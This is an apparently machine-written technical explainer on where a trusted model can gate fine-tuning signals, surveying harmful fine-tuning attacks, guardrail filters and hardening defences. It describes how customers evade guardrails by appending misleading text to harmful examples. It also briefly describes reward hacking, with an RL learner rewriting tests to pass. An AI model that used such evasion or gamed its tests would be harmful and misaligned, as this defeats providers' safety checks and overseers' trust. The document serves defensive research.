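# Where in the training pipeline a trusted model should gate the learning signal

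## How a training step works and where a gate can act

Gating the learning signal means having one AI model control what another learns during training. A language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps so that the output moves closer to a target or earns more reward. Developers usually give a model its safety behaviour, such as refusing to help with weapons, in a phase called alignment, but later training can undo that behaviour. If nobody has fully checked the data or rewards in that later training, a second model that the developer already trusts can limit what the first model learns from them.

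The *learner* is the model being trained. The *gatekeeper* is the trusted model whose judgement, outputs or weights limit what the learner learns. The *learning signal* consists of the targets, losses and rewards used to update the learner's weights, and the gradients computed from them. A *gate* is the operation by which the gatekeeper blocks, weakens or changes part of that signal.

### A customer with 10,000 examples

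OpenAI and other companies sell provider-run fine-tuning, in which a customer supplies data and the provider runs the training and hosts the result. Suppose a customer submits 10,000 examples, each a prompt with the response the customer wants. Of these, 9,500 are ordinary questions and answers from the customer's business. The other 500, or 5%, pair a dangerous request with a response that complies. The provider does not know how many of these dangerous examples there are or which ones they are.

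Further training that removes a model's safety behaviour, whether by intent or by accident, is usually called harmful fine-tuning. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a survey, covers both customers who poison their data on purpose and customers who never inspected it and so may not know it is harmful. In both cases the customer controls only the data, while the provider controls the algorithm, its settings and the deployment.

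Five hundred examples are probably more than enough, since the survey lists a 2023 attack that needed 100. In a test on Llama2-7B, a small open model, Huang and colleagues mixed harmful examples into a set of 1,000 for a sentiment-classification task. As the harmful share rose, the model gave more harmful answers but its accuracy on the task barely changed, so a customer who checked only the task would have seen nothing wrong. The absolute number of harmful examples seems to matter as well as the share. *Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) held the harmful share at 20% and found that larger datasets left the model less safe, though larger datasets also mean more training steps.

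### One supervised step

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the learner to reproduce given responses. The training program first splits an example into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The prompt x is context, and the tokens of the response y are the targets. At each position the learner assigns a probability π to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the response so far. The cross-entropy loss adds up how improbable the learner found the correct tokens:

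ℓ(x, y) = − Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

A target token adds 0.11 to the loss if the learner gave it a probability of 0.9, and 4.6 if the learner gave it 0.01. Prompt tokens add nothing. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) expresses this by giving each prompt token a weight of 0 and each token in the demonstrated response a weight of 1.

The program then computes the gradient, which lists how fast the loss would rise if each weight increased. It moves every weight a little in the opposite direction, by an amount proportional to the learning rate η. In practice it averages the gradients of a batch of examples before changing the weights. With batches of 32, one pass through the customer's file takes 313 steps, and about four batches in five contain at least one harmful example.

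Nothing in this step discounts those examples. Nguyen and colleagues write the update as two sums, one over benign examples and one over harmful ones, but the program has no labels to tell them apart. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) shows that the gradient of any common post-training method is the gradient of a log-probability times a coefficient. In SFT, that coefficient is 1 for every token. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that this is inefficient, since an example the model has already mastered gets the same coefficient as one it cannot do.

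Tokens with equal coefficients can still affect the update by different amounts. At the network's output layer, the gradient for a token is the gap between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, so a token the model gave a probability of 0.99 contributes almost nothing, while one it gave 0.01 contributes nearly the maximum. An aligned model gives a low probability to the opening words of a compliant answer to a dangerous request, so early in training the 500 harmful examples may well affect the update more per token than the routine ones.

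### One reinforcement learning step

In reinforcement learning (RL) the learner writes the responses itself. It samples several attempts at one prompt, and a scoring procedure, such as a set of software tests or a separate reward model, gives each attempt a reward. The program converts rewards into advantages, which measure how much better an attempt did than its siblings. In GRPO, a widely used method from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the advantage of attempt i is

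Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the learner makes eight attempts at a coding task and two pass the tests. Passing earns a reward of 1 and failing earns 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each passing attempt an advantage of +1.73 and each failing one −0.58. The update weights every token of an attempt by that attempt's advantage, which makes the tokens of passing attempts more probable and those of failing attempts less probable. If all eight attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt provides no learning signal.

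Suppose one of the two passing attempts passed because it rewrote the tests. This is reward hacking, which means earning high reward in a way the designer did not intend. The attempt gets the same +1.73 as the legitimate one. No one could have filtered it out before the step, because the model generated it during the step.

Methods also differ in how they treat failed attempts. In the variant that Song and colleagues use, a passing attempt gets a weight of one over the pass rate (here 4) and a failing attempt gets zero, so the update never pushes the model away from an attempt. The difference between a zero and a negative weight matters for RL gates because a gatekeeper can either penalise a flagged attempt or drop it from the update, which is called screening.

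Customers can also use this kind of training, through the reinforcement fine-tuning service OpenAI released in December 2024. Huang and colleagues list attacks that broke a model's alignment through GRPO.

### What a gatekeeper works with

The simplest gatekeeper is a guardrail model, a classifier that labels prompts or responses safe or unsafe. Huang and colleagues found that one such model passed 7.71% of harmful items as safe (its false negative rate) and wrongly flagged 3.64% of harmless ones. If those rates held for the customer's file, the model would let through about 39 of the 500 harmful examples and remove about 346 of the 9,500 harmless ones.

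Many gates also need a trusted set, a small set of examples the defender has checked. Research on these defences generally assumes that the provider has some dangerous questions with safe answers, and often some with harmful answers too. Huang and colleagues say the harmful answers must differ from the attacker's, because a defender who already had the attack data would have no problem left to solve.

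A reference model is a frozen copy of the aligned model from which training started. To measure how far the learner has drifted from it, developers use the KL divergence. With π for the learner and π₀ for the reference model,

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ over y of π(y | x) · log [ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ]

The sum runs over all possible responses y. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the learner assigns more probability to responses that are unlikely under the reference model. For example, suppose the reference model complies with a dangerous prompt 1% of the time and the learner, after some bad training, complies 50% of the time. If we count only "complies" and "refuses", the divergence is 1.61. Swapping the models gives 0.64, so their order matters.

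Computing the divergence between the two models exactly would require summing over every possible response, which is infeasible. Instead, as Lambert explains in *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training, programs estimate it by sampling responses from the learner and comparing the log-probabilities that the two models give them. In RL, developers have often subtracted a multiple of this divergence from the reward. Lambert reports that the recipes for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, two recent Chinese models, leave this penalty out, so a provider can't assume that a current recipe includes it.

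The last tool concerns which weights training changes. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze each original weight matrix W₀ and train two thin matrices A and B beside it, so that an input x to that layer produces

h = W₀x + BAx

B starts at zero, so the adapter changes nothing at first. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and an adapter of rank 8 (the width of the thin matrices), training adjusts about 65,500 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Subtracting BA from the merged weights restores the original weights.

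A LoRA adapter limits how many parameters training can change, but it is not a gate in itself, because the model can still learn harmful behaviour within that limit. The survey by Huang and colleagues includes a 2023 attack that removed a model's alignment using only LoRA. The adapter does keep everything the customer's data did to the model in a separate object, which the provider can examine, shrink or delete.

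### The update as one equation

Both kinds of step fit into one update, with θ for the learner's weights, n for the batch size and ∇ for the gradient:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η · M[ G( (1/n) Σᵢ aᵢ wᵢ ∇ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ) + β ∇R(θₜ) ) ]

After the last step, the provider may apply one more operation before release:

released model = F(final θ)

Plain SFT sets every aᵢ and wᵢ to 1 and β to 0, and leaves out G, M and F. For RL, yᵢ is an attempt by the learner and wᵢ is that attempt's advantage. Full RL methods also limit the size of each update and correct for attempts that came from a slightly older copy of the learner, but neither changes where a gate can act.

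| Place | Symbol | What a gate does there | What the gatekeeper supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example | aᵢ | Admits it (1) or drops it (0) | A verdict |
| Its target | yᵢ | Puts another response in place of the given one | A target, such as a refusal or a rewritten answer |
| Its loss weight | wᵢ | Makes an example or a token count for less | A graded verdict |
| An added loss term | βR | Pulls the learner back towards trusted behaviour | A distribution over next tokens |
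| The gradient | G | Removes or redirects part of it | A direction, often the gradient on a trusted set |
| The weights allowed to move | M | Confines the change to certain weights or directions | A map of what may move, often from comparing two checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) |
| The finished model | F | Repairs it or refuses to release it | A checkpoint to return towards, or a verdict on the model's answers |

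Dropping an example removes the same gradient as giving it a weight of zero, but a filter usually runs once, before training, while a weight can change at every step as the learner changes. Replacing the target can teach the learner a different response, which neither filtering nor weighting can do. If the gatekeeper drops all 500 harmful examples, the learner isn't trained on how to respond to dangerous requests, whereas putting 500 refusals in their place would train it to refuse.

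The larger difference is between gating before and after the examples' gradients are summed. Before the sum, the gatekeeper judges one example at a time and can be right about one and wrong about the next. Afterward, only a single averaged vector remains, and nothing in it marks the harmful part. The gatekeeper then needs an outside standard, such as a direction it knows to be bad, to identify that part. By the end of the run, the weights combine the contributions of 313 steps.

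This seems to be a reason to act as early as possible, but Huang and colleagues also report that fine-tuning on entirely benign data can weaken a model's safety. In that case, a gate that judges each example has nothing to remove, while a gate on the drift or on the finished model can still respond to the damage.

The equation also simplifies the update, since most training programs do not apply the raw gradient. AdamW, the optimiser in Huang and colleagues' tests, rescales each gradient entry by its recent size, carries over momentum from earlier steps and slightly shrinks all the trained weights at each step. The rescaling cancels almost all the effect of halving every loss weight, so only the relative weights of the examples matter. Momentum and shrinkage can still move a model weight after its gradient entry is set to zero, so a provider who wants certain weights fixed has to exclude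 them from the optimiser or restore them after each step.

### Sorting gates by what they change

Surveys usually sort these defences by when they act. Huang and colleagues use four stages: pre-training, alignment, fine-tuning and post-fine-tuning. *Surgery* (2026), which proposes a defence, uses the same four.

The first two stages come before the customer's data arrives. Apart from filtering the pre-training text, their defences mostly try to harden the model against bad training, so they do not gate the customer's signal. Such hardening may not last. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) reports tests of six of these defences on four open-weight models under three epochs (full passes through the data) of purely harmful training, and in most cases the resistance wore off. The attacker in these tests holds the weights and can train for as long as it likes, unlike the customer in the running example.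 The result is therefore weaker evidence against hardening in provider-run fine-tuning, but hardening is still a poor substitute for a gate.

Huang and colleagues' scheme is too coarse at the fine-tuning stage for someone choosing a gate, because it groups together methods with different requirements. Guardrail filters need a classifier that recognises harm, penalties on distance from the aligned model need a reference model worth staying close to, and mixing in safety examples needs a trusted set. Changes to the system prompt may need no gatekeeper at all. A provider with a good classifier but a poor reference model would want to distinguish between these methods.

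Sorting by stage also separates methods that belong together. Safe LoRA and SaLoRA both project what an adapter adds into a subspace chosen to protect alignment, yet the survey places Safe LoRA after fine-tuning and SaLoRA during it. In both cases, the provider needs to know whether that subspace captures what keeps the model safe. Sorting by the quantity a gate alters keeps such methods together and shows what each gatekeeper has to get right. The stage is still useful for budgeting, since a provider pays for hardening once per model and for most gates again with every customer.

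## Decide what the gate must stop and who controls training

Every gate in the update equation is an operation in a training program or on its output, so whoever runs that program decides whether to include the gate. Which gates are useful depends on what is going wrong. Five situations cover most of what a provider or developer will face.

| Situation | Who controls the data | Who runs training and holds the final weights | Gates that exist |
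|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious customer of a fine-tuning service | The customer | The provider | All seven |
| Accidental contamination | A customer or developer who has not checked all of it | The provider or developer | All seven |
| Benign-looking data that erodes safety | A customer or developer | The provider or developer | All seven, but a verdict on an example's content catches nothing |
| A learner that exploits its own reward | The learner writes the responses; a customer or developer supplies the prompts and the scoring | The provider or developer | All seven, but the filter has to run during training |
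| Weights released to the public | Anyone | Anyone | None after release |

A malicious customer often has a little more control than in the running example. *TRACE* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026), a method for repairing fine-tuned models, assumes that the customer also picks the number of epochs and the learning rate, within the provider's limits. At ten epochs, the learner trains on the 500 harmful examples ten times each, or 5,000 exposures in total. The customer can also rephrase examples that a guardrail model catches, so the 7.71% false negative rate is probably too low here.

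A simple filter is most likely to work when contamination is accidental. Nobody is trying to beat the gate, so its measured error rates are more likely to hold. The customer also wants a clean file and may help by deleting flagged lines or checking a trusted set.

A filter has nothing to remove when the training data looks benign. Emergent misalignment, broad misbehaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples, raises a similar problem when the flaw in each example is hard to see. A malicious customer may choose such data on purpose, so a clean-looking file is little evidence of good intent. In these cases, it can help to penalise drift, test the finished model, or gate the gradient or the model's weights. Loss weights can also help if the gatekeeper sets them by each example's effect on the learner rather than by its content.

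When the learner exploits its reward, the fault may lie in the scoring rather than the data. In OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide, the customer uploads prompts and writes a grader, a procedure that gives each response a number, and OpenAI's platform runs the training. A provider can inspect the prompts and the grader in advance, but the gatekeeper has to judge the responses during training. Replacing the learner's response with another model's answer is awkward because the learner didn't produce that answer, so the step becomes partly supervised training.

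### What commercial services check

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service. On May 7, 2026, it shut out organisations that had never used the service, and on July 2 it cut off those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start fine-tuning jobs until January 6, 2027. Their models will run until OpenAI retires the base models, which for GPT-4.1 happens on January 14.

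According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide, the service tests each finished model in 13 categories, including illicit advice, self-harm instructions and sexual content involving minors. Each category has a pass threshold. If too many examples fail in any category, OpenAI blocks deployment and tells the customer which categories failed. It also advises customers to run their own evaluations.

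OpenAI screens the training file too. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a post on the company's forum, a customer quotes an error message about "too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies". The customer says the file was clean and that OpenAI's public moderation model flagged nothing in it, even at a very low threshold. This is one person's account, but the wording of the message suggests that the check accepts or rejects the whole file and tolerates some bad examples. In the running example, such a check would either reject all 9,500 good examples along with the bad ones or let the provider train on all 500 bad ones.

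Microsoft, which offers fine-tuning of OpenAI models on its own cloud, described a similar pair of checks when it introduced fine-tuning for GPT-4. Microsoft scans the training data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, and the job fails if anything exceeds a set severity. After training, Microsoft simulates conversations with the new model to check for harmful content before making it available for deployment. When a customer pauses a job, Microsoft evaluates the resulting checkpoint before anyone can deploy it. Testing only the final model would miss a harmful checkpoint from halfway through training. OpenAI also lets customers use the checkpoints from a job's last three epochs.

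The data check can reject honest customers' training data. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, describes a classifier project whose training data failed the check for violence. The flagged lines were essential to the classifier, and the organisation already had Microsoft's approval to modify the content filters on deployed models. Cohen (2024), in *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't*, reports that Microsoft rejected a file that OpenAI's moderation tool had passed.

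Microsoft names the harm types when it rejects a file, and it doesn't charge for a job that fails this way. Honest customers need that information, but it can also give malicious customers free feedback as they disguise their data, which is a good reason to test the finished model as well.

For reinforcement fine-tuning, Microsoft names reward hacking as a risk and shows customers the responses and grades at each checkpoint. Customers can intervene if they notice a problem, but the display doesn't itself change any training updates, so it isn't a gate. These documents describe gates on the submitted file and the finished model, but none describes rewriting examples, reweighting the loss or altering gradients.

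A provider that hosts a model can also monitor its use. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* page describes keeping flagged traffic to certain OpenAI models for up to 30 days for automated checks. This can reveal misuse that every gate missed, though it doesn't change what a model learns.

### Why release ends most gates

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone who downloads them controls the whole training update. An attacker writes the training program and will leave every gate at its plain SFT setting. A null-space gate, which removes the part of each gradient that would disturb safety, protects a model only while someone runs it. Refusing to release the model is the last gate a developer has. A fine-tuning service that lets customers download their models also has no control over any training after the download.

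The developer still chooses the weights the attacker starts from. Hardening means choosing weights on which harmful training works poorly. The developer is at a disadvantage because they commit to a defence before release, while the attacker sees the weights before deciding how long to train.

*A Few Steps Further*, from researchers at Ben-Gurion University and Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham, sorts fifteen such defences into two strategies. Anchoring is meant to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour. Self-destruction allows that learning but is meant to make it wreck the model's general ability, so that the attacker ends up with a useless model.

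The fifteen also reduce to four loss templates. Write L_align for the ordinary alignment loss, which is low when the model refuses harmful requests and answers benign ones well, and L_c for the loss on benign tasks alone. A *robust basin* defence such as Vaccine trains against the worst small change δ to the weights or internal activations:

minimise  max over δ in Δ of L_align(θ + δ) + λ L_c(θ)

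The protection covers changes inside the set Δ, and an attacker can train until the weights leave it.

*Information removal*, as in RepNoise, raises the loss on harmful answers, L_h, and adds a term that scrambles the model's internal activations on harmful text:

minimise  L_align(θ) − μ L_h(θ) + ν R_purge(θ)

This acts on the representations the model has at the time of the defence. Later training can build new ones.

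A *look-ahead* defence runs a simulated attack, takes the resulting weights θ′ and penalises what it finds there:

minimise  L_align(θ) + λ R(θ′)

The defence is anchoring if R is low when the attacked model still refuses, and self-destruction if R is low when the attacked model has become useless. Booster, an anchoring method, simulates a single harmful step, whereas TAR simulates several.

A *coupling trap* skips the simulation and ties harmful progress directly to benign failure:

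minimise  L_align(θ) + L_couple(θ)

SDD, for instance, teaches the model to answer dangerous questions with fluent but irrelevant text, in the hope that unlearning this habit will also damage the model's ability to follow instructions. Once the weights are public, nothing ensures that unlearning the habit will still cause that damage.

### Training for longer

In their three-epoch tests, the same researchers tried six defences on each of four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained LoRA adapters on 9,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs at three learning rates, which gave 72 defended runs and 12 undefended runs for comparison. A judge model scored the answers to 1,000 held-out harmful prompts from 0 to 1, by how useful each was for the harmful request.

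Harmfulness rose in all 72 defended runs, by 0.372 on average, though the smallest rise was only 0.022. The comparison with undefended models is stronger evidence than the count of runs. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models ended with harmfulness between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one ended at 0.528. In most runs, harmfulness climbed during the same part of the first epoch as in the undefended model, so the defences often did little to delay it.

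How well a defence works also depends on what happens to the model's general ability. With Vaccine on Llama-2, harmfulness rose from 0.013 to 0.393 while accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 0.451 to 0.537, so the attacker got a model that was both more harmful and more capable. With VAA, another basin defence, harmfulness on Qwen3 ended at 0.241, but accuracy fell from 0.455 to 0.255, roughly what guessing would score on four-option questions. On Zephyr, VAA kept harmfulness from exceeding 0.069, but the developer would have had to release a less accurate model, which scored 0.425 against 0.664 for the undefended one.

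The experiment used one random seed per run, one dataset and no information-removal defence. The attack was also fairly naive and was not tailored to any defence, so a determined attacker could presumably do better.

### The case for longer simulated attacks

A team mostly at Tsinghua University draws a more hopeful lesson in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026). If earlier defences failed because they simulated only a few steps of attack, the obvious remedy is to simulate more. Their method, PATCHER, works in rounds:

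1. Copy the current model and train the copy on harmful data for 300 steps.
2. Subtract the original weights from the copy's weights. The difference δ is the attack vector.
3. Train the original for 1,000 steps to give safe answers both as it stands and with δ added to its weights.

Fifteen rounds complete the hardening. With equal emphasis on the two conditions, the loss in step 3 is

½ L_safe(θ + δ) + ½ L_safe(θ)

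Using the same δ for 1,000 steps is what makes long simulations affordable. PATCHER took 2.25 hours where ordinary safety training took one.

The team also derives a bound on how far the gradient used in hardening can lie from the one needed against an attack of T_test steps, when the simulation has T_train steps:

relative error ≤ η [ M₋ T_test + M₊ G (T_test − T_train) ] + terms of order η²

Here M₋ and M₊ measure how quickly the gradients of the harmful and safe losses change as the weights move, and G limits the size of the harmful gradient relative to the safe one. Longer simulations shrink the gap T_test − T_train. But M₋ T_test depends only on the attacker, so the guarantee weakens as the attack gets longer, even if the developer simulates every step. The bound also assumes the real attack uses the same data and learning rate as the simulated one.

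In the main test, the attacker trained all the weights of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, on 200 harmful examples mixed with 800 maths problems. With ordinary safety training, the attacked model fully complied with 56.0%, 38.8% and 58.6% of harmful prompts on three benchmarks. PATCHER cut these rates to 18.2%, 18.1% and 26.5%. Vaccine, Booster and TAR all did worse than ordinary safety training in this test, which fits the findings of *A Few Steps Further*. On Llama3-8B, PATCHER still beat the alternatives, but the model fully complied with more than 55% of harmful prompts on two of the three benchmarks.

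The attack ran for 2,000 steps, nearly seven times the simulated length, so the protection does not end at the simulated length. PATCHER also kept its lead when the team varied the number of attack steps on a fixed dataset. Other changes to the attack weakened the protection more. Averaged over the three benchmarks, compliance was about 21% in the main test and 64% when the attacker raised the learning rate fivefold, against 80% for ordinary safety training. An attack that used a preference-based loss, DPO, followed by supervised training brought compliance to between 42% and 45%, about the same as for ordinary safety training. The distance and direction the weights move may matter more than the number of steps.

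The main tests in the two papers differ a good deal in size:

| | *A Few Steps Further* | PATCHER, main test |
|---|---|---|
| Weights trained | LoRA adapter | All |
| Distinct harmful examples | 9,000 | 200 |
| Benign examples | None | 800 |
| Steps × batch size | 3,375 × 8 | 2,000 × 4 |
| Harmful examples seen, with repeats | 27,000 | About 1,600 |
| Learning rate | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ |

*A Few Steps Further* exposed models to about 17 times as much harmful data in its attack. An attack's strength also depends on which weights it trains, since training all of them can do more damage per step than training an adapter. The closest comparison is PATCHER's own LoRA test at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, where compliance reached 61% with a rank-32 adapter, against 67.5% after ordinary safety training. PATCHER was not among the six defences tested in the longer attack, so we don't know how it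 would perform against 27,000 harmful examples, but the LoRA result is not encouraging.

PATCHER's main test resembles fine-tuning on a customer's file more than an attack on released weights. In the running example, the learner would process 500 harmful examples in one epoch, 5,000 in ten and 15,000 in 30. Li and colleagues tested up to 30 epochs to cover the limits of commercial services. A provider can cap the epochs and the learning rate to keep an attack near the size that hardening has withstood, and can also add gates. A developer who releases weights can do neither, and should expect hardening to delay an attack at most.

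## Filter examples before training

The simplest gate is a filter, which sets aᵢ in the update equation to 1 or 0 for every example before training starts. The provider works through four steps:

1. Give every example a score s(x, y), where a higher score means that harm is more likely.
2. Set a threshold τ.
3. Drop every example that scores τ or more.
4. Train the learner on the rest as usual.

The training program itself doesn't change, so a provider can add a filter to any recipe. The score can come from a list of banned words, a guardrail model, or an LLM judge, which is a general-purpose language model that reads each example against written instructions. A guardrail model assigns a raw score z to each of the verdicts "safe" and "unsafe", and the provider can turn these into a probability of harm:

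s(x, y) = 1 / (1 + exp(z_safe − z_unsafe))

Lowering the threshold catches more harmful examples but drops more harmless ones. At the error rates that Huang and colleagues measured, 43% of what the filter dropped from the customer's file would be ordinary business data. If a leaked harmful example costs the provider c₁ and a dropped harmless one costs c₂, the best threshold minimises

c₁ · 500 · FNR(τ) + c₂ · 9,500 · FPR(τ)

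Here FNR is the false negative rate and FPR is the share of harmless examples that the filter drops. The provider would normally set c₁ far above c₂, but has to guess at the 500. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) uses the threshold with the highest F1 score, which balances the share of flagged material that is unwanted against the share of unwanted material that the filter flags. That works for comparing filters fairly, but a safety filter should probably use a lower threshold, because F1 doesn't penalize missing a harmful example more than dropping a harmless one.

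### What a few missed examples do

*Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) tests this procedure under the name rejection sampling. The learner was Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small aligned model, and the customer's file was PureBad, a dataset of only harmful examples. A guardrail model removed the examples it flagged, and the researchers trained the learner on the rest. GPT-4o then judged the learner's answers to the harmful prompts in two benchmarks, AdvBench and HEx-PHI. The safety score is the percentage of answers that GPT-4o judged safe.

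In two of the runs, the researchers first added a short misleading passage to the end of every harmful response. They wrote one passage to fool the Granite Guardian family of guardrails and another to fool the Llama Guard family.

| Filter | False negative rate | AdvBench safety | HEx-PHI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training at all | – | 90.19% | 75.45% |
| Training without a filter | – | 3.27% | 4.85% |
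| Granite Guardian-3.1-2B | 3% | 79.23% | 56.36% |
| Llama Guard-3-8B | 18% | 56.35% | 40.61% |
| Llama Guard-3-8B, misleading text | 22% | 26.92% | 19.09% |
| Granite Guardian-3.1-2B, misleading text | 34% | 14.81% | 3.63% |

When a filter missed only 3% of the harmful examples, the model's safety score still fell 11 points on AdvBench and 19 on HEx-PHI. When the filter missed 34%, the HEx-PHI score was no better than with no filter. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, stayed near 47% throughout.

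The misleading text raised Llama Guard's false negative rate by only four points, but the AdvBench score fell by more than half, so the number of missed examples doesn't explain the whole drop. The examples that got through may have been more damaging, or the learner may have picked up something different from responses that ended in the added text. Chance variation between runs could also explain part of the drop.

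Even so, the filter did well compared with other methods. On the same all-harmful file, without misleading text, Vaccine scored 10.96% on AdvBench and Safe LoRA scored 3.88%. Only a method that weights the loss token by token did better than the filter, scoring 89.42%.

### How many examples leak from the customer's file

For the customer's 500 harmful examples, the rates above give:

| False negative rate | Harmful examples that pass | Exposures in ten epochs | Share of the remaining file |
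|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 15 | 150 | 0.16% |
| 18% | 90 | 900 | 0.9% |
| 34% | 170 | 1,700 | 1.8% |

The last column assumes that the filter keeps all 9,500 business examples. The survey by Huang and colleagues lists an attack that needed 100 harmful examples, so 170 looks like enough to do serious damage and 90 is worryingly close, but 15 may be tolerable.

The safety scores apply less directly to this file than the counts do. Everything that passed the filter in the PureBad experiment was harmful, whereas the customer's file would mix the leaked examples with thousands of harmless ones. *Shape it Up!* also tested a more ordinary mix, with nine parts school maths problems, one part PureBad and one part trusted safe examples. Plain training on that mix gave an AdvBench score of 89.50%, and filtering raised it to 94.23%. Filtering also gave the best maths accuracy of the methods compared.

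Much of the protection there came from the trusted examples. Adding them to the all-harmful file raised the filtered model's AdvBench score from 79.23% to 99.23%. A provider with a trusted set can therefore tolerate a filter that misses somewhat more harmful examples.

A filter with a poor scorer can miss harmful examples even when it drops enough data to remove them all. SEAL, a method in the same comparison, learns from a trusted set which examples to keep, then drops the lowest-ranked fifth of the customer's data. In the maths mix, a tenth of that data was harmful, so SEAL could have removed every harmful example, but the model still scored 15.77% on AdvBench. The comparison is slightly unfair to SEAL because it used the trusted examples to train only its selector, not the learner.

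### Why a measured error rate may not hold

A guardrail's false negative rate depends on the dataset. The researchers suggest that guardrails differ on PureBad partly because their makers trained them on different definitions of harm. A guardrail that does well on weapons questions may do badly on a customer's financial fraud examples, and an average over a benchmark hides the difference.

Small test sets add uncertainty. If a provider checks 100 harmful examples and the guardrail misses three, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6% to 8.5%. Between 3 and 43 harmful examples in the customer's file could then get through, even if the file perfectly resembles the test set.

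A malicious customer makes sure it doesn't. The misleading passage raised Granite Guardian-3.1-2B from 3% to 34% without changing the harmful part of any response.

The passage written for Granite Guardian barely affected Llama Guard-3-8B, whose miss rate went from 18% to 19%. This suggests running guardrails from two families and dropping any example that either one flags. If their misses were independent, only about 6.5% of the altered examples would pass both (0.34 × 0.19), or 32 of the 500. In practice the misses probably overlap, since some examples are hard for any classifier, and an attacker could try to fool both guardrails at once. The provider would also lose every harmless example that either guardrail flagged.

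Checking examples one at a time has a basic limit, even if every verdict is correct. *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025) showed that examples that are each harmless can together teach a model something harmful. The customer's data doesn't have to carry hidden information to do harm, since *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that data a classifier passes as harmless can still erode a model's safety.

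### A test with known bad examples

In July 2026, Rosser and Lee published *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, which compares several ways of scoring examples. They began with an easy case, fine-tuning a model on a mix of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 harmless conversations. This produced emergent misalignment, and 18.72% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. Training on harmless conversations alone did not produce it, so a good enough filter could in principle remove the problem.

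They tried four kinds of scorer:

- An LLM judge, Gemini 3 Flash, read each example and scored it from −5 to 5 against a description of the behaviour.
- A probe, which is a simple linear classifier, scored each example from a model's internal activations.
- An activation method compared how fine-tuning shifted the model's activations on an example with how it shifted them on prompts that bring out the behaviour.
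- EK-FAC, a gradient-based method, estimated how much each example influenced the behaviour.

The probe shows how a scorer can work without reading the text as a judge does. The researchers had a larger model write responses that strongly showed the behaviour and others that strongly lacked it, and then trained the probe to separate the two sets. With h(x) for the average activations on example x, μ for their average over the training data and ŵ for the direction that separates the two sets, the score is

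s(x) = ŵᵀ(h(x) − μ)

For each method, Rosser and Lee removed the 6,000 examples with the highest scores and retrained the model.

| Method | Bad examples removed | Bad examples left | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 6,000 | 18.72% |
| Random removal | 3,019 | 2,981 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 1,751 | 12.15% |
| Activation method | 4,058 | 1,942 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 1,417 | 2.65% |
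| LLM judge | 5,837 | 163 | 0.00% |
| Removal by true label | 6,000 | 0 | 0.00% |

The judge caught 97.3% of the bad examples and missed 163. The model trained on the filtered data gave no misaligned answers out of 800, though its true rate could still be as high as about 0.4%. As in the rejection-sampling experiment, the number of bad examples that got through was an imperfect guide to the harm. EK-FAC removed more bad examples than the activation method, but the resulting model gave twice as many misaligned answers.

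This set-up favours the filter in two ways. Rosser and Lee knew how many examples were bad and removed exactly that many, but a provider wouldn't know the number. If they had removed only 3,000, even a perfect ranking would have left 3,000 bad examples in the file. The bad examples also came from one source and covered one subject, so a scorer may have been able to find them partly by topic.

*Concept Influence* (2026) reports a similar success with scores that trace a behaviour to training examples. Removing the highest-scoring examples substantially reduced emergent misalignment, and training on only the worst 10% to 20% could make a model more "evil" than training on the full mix. However, some of the simpler scores sometimes failed completely when the data came from another domain, such as school maths. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) reports that such methods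 were also inconsistent against subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data with no visible sign of it.

### Filtering habits out of an assistant

Rosser and Lee's main experiment gave the filters a harder job. They took OLMo 3 7B, an open model, from the point just before its developers fine-tuned it as an assistant. They then trained a rank-64 LoRA adapter on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the developers' own fine-tuning data. Seven behaviours became more common:

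- using bold text and similar formatting
- presenting both sides of a question
- citing ethical frameworks
- leaning liberal on political questions
- giving answers favourable to the Chinese government
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

For each behaviour, they ranked all the examples with each scorer, removed the top 10% or 25%, retrained the adapter and scored its answers to 100 questions. They compared the results with those from removing the same number of examples at random.

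Targeted removal rarely worked better than random removal, except for refusal. Filtering with the probe appeared to reduce references to ethical frameworks, but the model from that run had barely learned to act as an assistant, and it scored low on the other behaviours too.

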